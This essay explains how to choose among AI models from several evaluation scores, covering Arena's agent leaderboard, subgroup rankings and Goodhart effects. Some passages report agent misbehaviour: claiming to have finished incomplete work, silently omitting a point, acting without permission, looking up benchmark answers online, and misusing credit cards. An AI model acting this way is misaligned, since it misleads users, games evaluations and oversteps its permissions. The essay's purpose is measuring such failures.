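A company that has tested several models on preference, reasoning and code still has to choose one. It can take a weighted sum of the scores, set minimum requirements and rank the models that meet them, or discard only the models that another model beats on every measure.

### Weights, minimums and unbeaten models

Suppose models X and Y have these scores out of 100, where preference is a win rate against the same opponent:

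| | Preference | Reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 62 | 70 | 50 |
| Model Y | 55 | 72 | 60 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that total 1. With weights of 0.6 for preference and 0.2 each for reasoning and code, X wins 61.2 to 59.4. With equal weights, Y wins 62.3 to 60.7. If reasoning and code always have equal weights, X leads only when preference gets more than 46% of the total weight.

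Both leads are also small. If each score came from its own set of 500 questions, the margin of error would be about 4 points for the 1.8-point lead and about 3.5 points for the 1.7-point lead. Neither lead would then show which model is better, even if we were sure of the weights.

Changing the scale can have the same effect as changing the weights. Some evaluators divide each score by that measure's range across all candidates, so that one measure doesn't dominate because its scores are more spread out. Suppose the candidates' scores span 20 points on preference, 20 on reasoning and 50 on code. X's 7-point lead on preference becomes 0.35, while Y's leads become 0.10 on reasoning and 0.20 on code. With equal weights, X now wins, although Y won before the rescaling.

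A weighted sum also lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another, which a minimum requirement prevents. A company that requires at least 55 on code rejects X however much people like its answers, and can then rank the remaining models by win rate. OpenAI's promise to block a launch over deception, even when A/B tests look good, is such a requirement. But a tiny difference near the minimum can decide the outcome. On 500 problems, a code score of 53 has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the model's true score may be 55 or higher.

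The most cautious method discards a model only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It would discard a model Z with scores of 54, 70 and 58, because Y beats it on all three, but would keep both X and Y. The method needs no weights, since Y would rank above Z under any positive weights. But it may leave many models to choose from. If the measures were unrelated, the chance that one of two models beat the other on all of them would be 25% for three measures and under 1% for eight.

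On November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) had enough cost data to plot 59 coding agents by overall score and median cost per task. Excluding every agent that another beat on both measures left 15. GPT-6 Astra was excluded because Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher (1,291 versus 1,279) and cost less ($2.17 a task versus $13.43). The remaining agents ranged from one cent to $33.11 a task, so a buyer still had to decide how much a higher score was worth.

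Some models can never win on a weighted sum, even though no other model beats them on every measure. Suppose three models score 80 and 40, 40 and 80, and 55 and 55 on two measures. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two models gets at least 60, so the third, which gets 55, always loses. But if the rule is a minimum of 50 on both measures, only the third model passes. Choosing how to combine the measures is therefore as much a decision about priorities as choosing the weights.

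### Arena's leaderboard for agents

In June 2026 Arena, which had dropped the name LMArena in January, launched a leaderboard for agents that doesn't use votes between two answers. A user gives one agent a job, such as building a website, and the agent may search the web, write files and run commands. Arena picks the agent's main model at random for each session and then extracts five signals from what happens:

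| Signal in June 2026 | What Arena measured | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | User |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the fix after correcting the agent | User |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after one failed through its own error | Computer |
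| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much a model changes the outcome compared with an average model:

effect of model m = E[Y(m)] − average over all models j of E[Y(j)]

Y(m) is the outcome a session would have if model m ran it, and E is the average over sessions. Nobody can run the same session with every model, but Arena assigns models at random, so the sessions m receives are on average like the others, and their average outcome is a fair estimate of E[Y(m)]. The calculation gives more weight to recent sessions. Arena then averages the effects across the signals with equal weights and calls the result "net improvement".

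Random assignment matters because people would otherwise give harder tasks to models they trust. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak model on 80% and 40%. If users gave the strong model four hard tasks for every easy one, and the weak model the reverse, the strong model would succeed 66% of the time and the weak model 72%. If tasks were assigned at random and half were hard, the figures would be 75% and 60%, which puts the models in the right order.

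Random assignment doesn't make Arena's users representative of other people or their verdicts correct. If a user approves a program without noticing that it rearranges a list, the approval still counts as a success. The assignment is also imperfect. Arena (2026) explains in its guide to Agent Mode that the system may switch models during a session if a response is likely to fail, so a user's later verdict may concern the work of two models.

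A signal that uses only some of the sessions can be misleading in a less obvious way. Under the June definition, steerability counted only what happened after a correction. Suppose one model makes mistakes on 10 tasks in 100 and fixes 5 of them, while another makes mistakes on 40 and fixes 28. The second scores higher, 70% against 50%, but leaves 12 tasks unfixed, compared with 5 for the first. Random assignment gave the models similar tasks, but each model's score counted only the tasks where it had made a mistake.

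Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) acknowledges this flaw. On September 30, Arena extended steerability to every turn it can judge, so that models earn credit for getting things right the first time. On October 12, it corrected a similar fault in bash recovery, which had given no credit for sessions without errors. The new version, bash reliability, measures failures per command. Arena's old rules had also counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, so a judge model now identifies failures instead. Many models' scores on this signal shifted as a result.

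In November Arena also dropped tool hallucination, because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. The other definitions stayed the same, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Arena's announcements. The signals are weighted equally, so each of the remaining four now counts for 25% of the overall score instead of 20%. Three of them depend on how users react, which raises the share of users' opinions from 60% to 75%. The fourth relies on a judge model, with the risks of error and leniency already described.

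### What the overall figure leaves out

Averaging several signals hides how a model did on each one, just as averaging over prompts hides how it did on each prompt. Suppose one model is 15 points above average on task completion and praise but 9 points below on steerability and bash reliability, while another is 3 points above on all four. Both have a net improvement of 3 points, but a user who wants to hand over a task and leave should probably choose differently from one who expects to correct the agent as it works.

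Arena's coding results show this effect. Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall index by 107 points, with 1,487 to Claude Opus 5.5's 1,380. On task completion, the new name for confirmed success, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 1,346, followed by Fable 5.2 with 1,338 and Opus 5.5 with 1,334. Fable's large overall lead therefore came from the other signals. Someone who cares mainly about users confirming that the job is done could choose Sonnet at $8.38 a task, about a quarter of Fable's price.

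Arena has charted cost beside net improvement, but cost was not one of the signals. In October, GPT-6 Astra was 15.15% above average and cost $4.12 a task, while GPT-6.1 Sol was 13.72% above average and cost $0.75. Paying five and a half times as much for another 1.4 points might make sense for a difficult repair but not for thousands of routine ones.

A score measured against the average can also fall when the model hasn't changed. If three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the first is 10 points above average. If a fourth model with a score of 80% is added, the first is only 5 points above. Since November 18, according to Releasebot, Arena has anchored its scores to a set of established models, which prevents this. Arena also offers the raw score for each signal and six narrower indexes, covering work, coding, chat, task outcomes, tool use and steering.

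The total does not include the Alignment Index, which Arena (2026) introduced on October 8 based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. The index counts three kinds of failure: acting without the user's permission, attributing to the user something they didn't say or choose, and claiming to have finished incomplete work. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the highest-scoring models on this index, although its strongest setting ranked only 13th on the Coding Index in November.

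The Alignment Index can catch failures that the other signals reward. Releasebot reproduces an example in which a user asks an agent to put all their notes into slides, and the agent omits one of the eight points without telling them. If the user doesn't notice and clicks "approve", the session counts as a completed task, but under the rules Arena adopted on November 17 it also counts as a deceptive completion. Before that date, the index relied partly on user objections. Judge models from several labs now evaluate each sampled session in full, and a session counts as a failure only if most of them classify it as one.

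Using models from several labs as judges is a sensible precaution, since Arena found that judge models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. If three judges each made independent errors on 10% of sessions, their majority would be wrong on 2.8%, but a majority vote would not remove errors they share. The new method found more failures in most models but left their order much the same, which suggests that the index is better for comparing models than for estimating how often one misbehaves. Arena reports the index separately, so a buyer can set a minimum for it. If it were averaged with praise and task completion, a popular agent could still score well after deleting files without permission.

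### Rankings for different users

Arena (2026) wrote in August that a single agent leaderboard based only on performance was "no longer sufficient", and added categories and task costs. Outside researchers have gone further and proposed that users set the priorities themselves.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, first examined which prompts an Arena ranking is based on. They sorted 135,634 prompts and votes from April to July 2025 into 400 narrow topics, then grouped these into 53 broader ones. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, so a translator or a nurse reading the overall ranking would be relying heavily on what programmers asked. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them. One question, about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", came up 205 times.

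The team then built an interface in which people select topics, weight them and see how the ranking changes. This is consistent with the theorem in favour of win rates, which leaves the choice of prompts open. A hospital, for example, could reweight Arena's votes to match its own questions and get a more relevant win rate. Ten practitioners tried the interface, and the interviews suggest that it helped them read rankings more critically. The study was not designed to show that they chose better models, and was too small to do so.

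More detailed choices also have fewer votes to support them. The votes cover 53 models, two per comparison, so each model averages about 97 votes in each of the 53 broader topics, with a margin of error of about 10 points. In each of the 400 narrow topics, it averages about 13 votes, with a margin of 27 points, which is almost useless for ranking. Jung and colleagues settled on 400 topics as a compromise because finer ones would have made the models even harder to distinguish.

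Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, propose publishing a few rankings instead of one. They used about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages and fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings to groups of votes, such as those in one language or on one task. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough probability. To choose a small set, a simple algorithm takes the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes until enough are covered. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking.

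That comparison favors the five rankings because a vote counts as covered if any one of them predicted it. Two rankings in opposite orders would cover nearly every vote between models ranked far apart, even if people had voted at random. The five rankings are useful only if readers can tell beforehand which one applies to them.

Language may provide such a rule. Moondra and colleagues found that rankings for one language or language family predicted votes within that group much better than the global ranking did, but rankings for one task did not. Grok 4 ranked in the top five globally but last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this is probably noise, because a ranking of 52 models has 51 scores to adjust and can fit a few hundred votes closely by chance. Grouping votes by language separated the models more than grouping them at random, which is evidence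 of a real difference, but predicting new votes in each language would be a better test.

The team also points out that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each is matched by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This can happen without deep disagreement between groups. If everyone had the same 64% chance of preferring the better model, 64 votes in 100 would go one way and 36 the other, so 36 votes from each side, or 72 in total, would cancel.

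### What finer measurement costs

Running agents on many tasks is expensive. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. The strongest models can cost far more. At the median price on Arena's Coding Index, 500 tasks would cost roughly $16,600 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $110 with GPT-6.1 Terra on its medium setting. Expert reviewers and rubric writers cost extra.

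For that money, Kapoor and colleagues learned things that a success rate would not have shown. They used a language model to help read the agents' logs and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and that others had misused credit cards when booking flights. They also found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, so a buyer who assumed the opposite might pay more for worse results.

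Evaluators can reduce the cost by measuring in stages. A company with 20 candidate models might use a cheap automatic test to reject those that clearly miss a minimum, then pay experts to examine the best four. It would need to set that minimum low enough that random error seldom eliminates a good model. Sharing results also reduces the cost. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, so other researchers can look for new kinds of failure without running the agents again.

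### Choosing the flattering number

More measures also give a developer more chances to find one on which its model looks good. If ten models are equally good and luck alone decides their ranking on each of five unrelated measures, each model has a 41% chance of coming first on at least one. With ten measures, the chance is 65%. Correcting for many comparisons, as in the earlier test of reasoning questions, works only if readers know how many measures the developer tried.

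This could easily happen with the real results on Arena's coding page. Fable 5.2 leads the index, Sonnet 5.5 leads on task completion, and Arena recommends Gemini 4 Carbon for "near-frontier performance" at a tenth of the price. Each description is fair and would make a good advertisement. Agreeing in advance on one number, such as a win rate, may leave less room for this, but developers could still choose among versions of a model in the private testing that Singh and colleagues documented on a single-score leaderboard.

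In both cases, the remedy is for the evaluator to write down the prompts, measures, weights and minimums before seeing the results, then publish every result. Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers part of this. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the method but can't reproduce every score. Since July 2025 it has also logged every change of method. It lists only publicly available models, so a developer can't advertise the score of a version nobody can use.

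The drawback of fixing measures in advance is that some turn out to be bad. If Arena had kept its original definition of steerability, it would still be rewarding models for making mistakes they could fix. An evaluator who changes a definition can limit suspicion by scoring the same sessions under the old and new versions, so readers can see which models gained. Arena promised to publish past scores recalculated under its new definitions, which would allow this comparison.

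### When a measure becomes a training target

In their summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Rubrics and tests are especially easy to turn into targets because a program can apply them to millions of answers during training. For example, the Olmo team found that training on IFEval alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores.

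Votes can become a training target too. In October 2026 Arena reported training image generators on 5 million of its own votes combined with rubric scores. One, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. In another project, agents tested applications by clicking through them, and training on their verdicts alone raised a model by 50 Arena points, enough to raise an even chance of winning a head-to-head vote to 57%. These gains may be real, since people may well have preferred the new outputs for good reasons, but the leaderboard is no longer an independent check on a model trained with its votes.

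Some companies sell the material for such training. Toloka runs a leaderboard of agents on private tasks and advertises that the models have never trained on them. On the same page, it offers the leaderboard's benchmarks for sale to train and test models. If a buyer trained a model on those tasks, the model's later scores on them would be meaningless.

Developers can protect a measure by keeping part of it out of training. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, and a developer trains on 12 and holds back 8. If the share of criteria met rises from 50% to 75% on the 12 and from 50% to 72% on the 8, the model has probably improved beyond the criteria it was trained on. A rise to only 53% on the 8 would suggest that it mostly learned to meet the 12. But criteria written by the same person may all miss the same thing, so it is safer to hold back a different kind of measure as well. For a model trained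 on test results, that could be maintainers' reviews.

If developers repeatedly use a measure to choose between versions of a model, luck inflates the winner's score, even if they held the measure out of training. This happens with private variants on Arena. Developers can avoid it by using one set of tasks to choose a version, then testing that version once on another set that nobody has used for training or selection.
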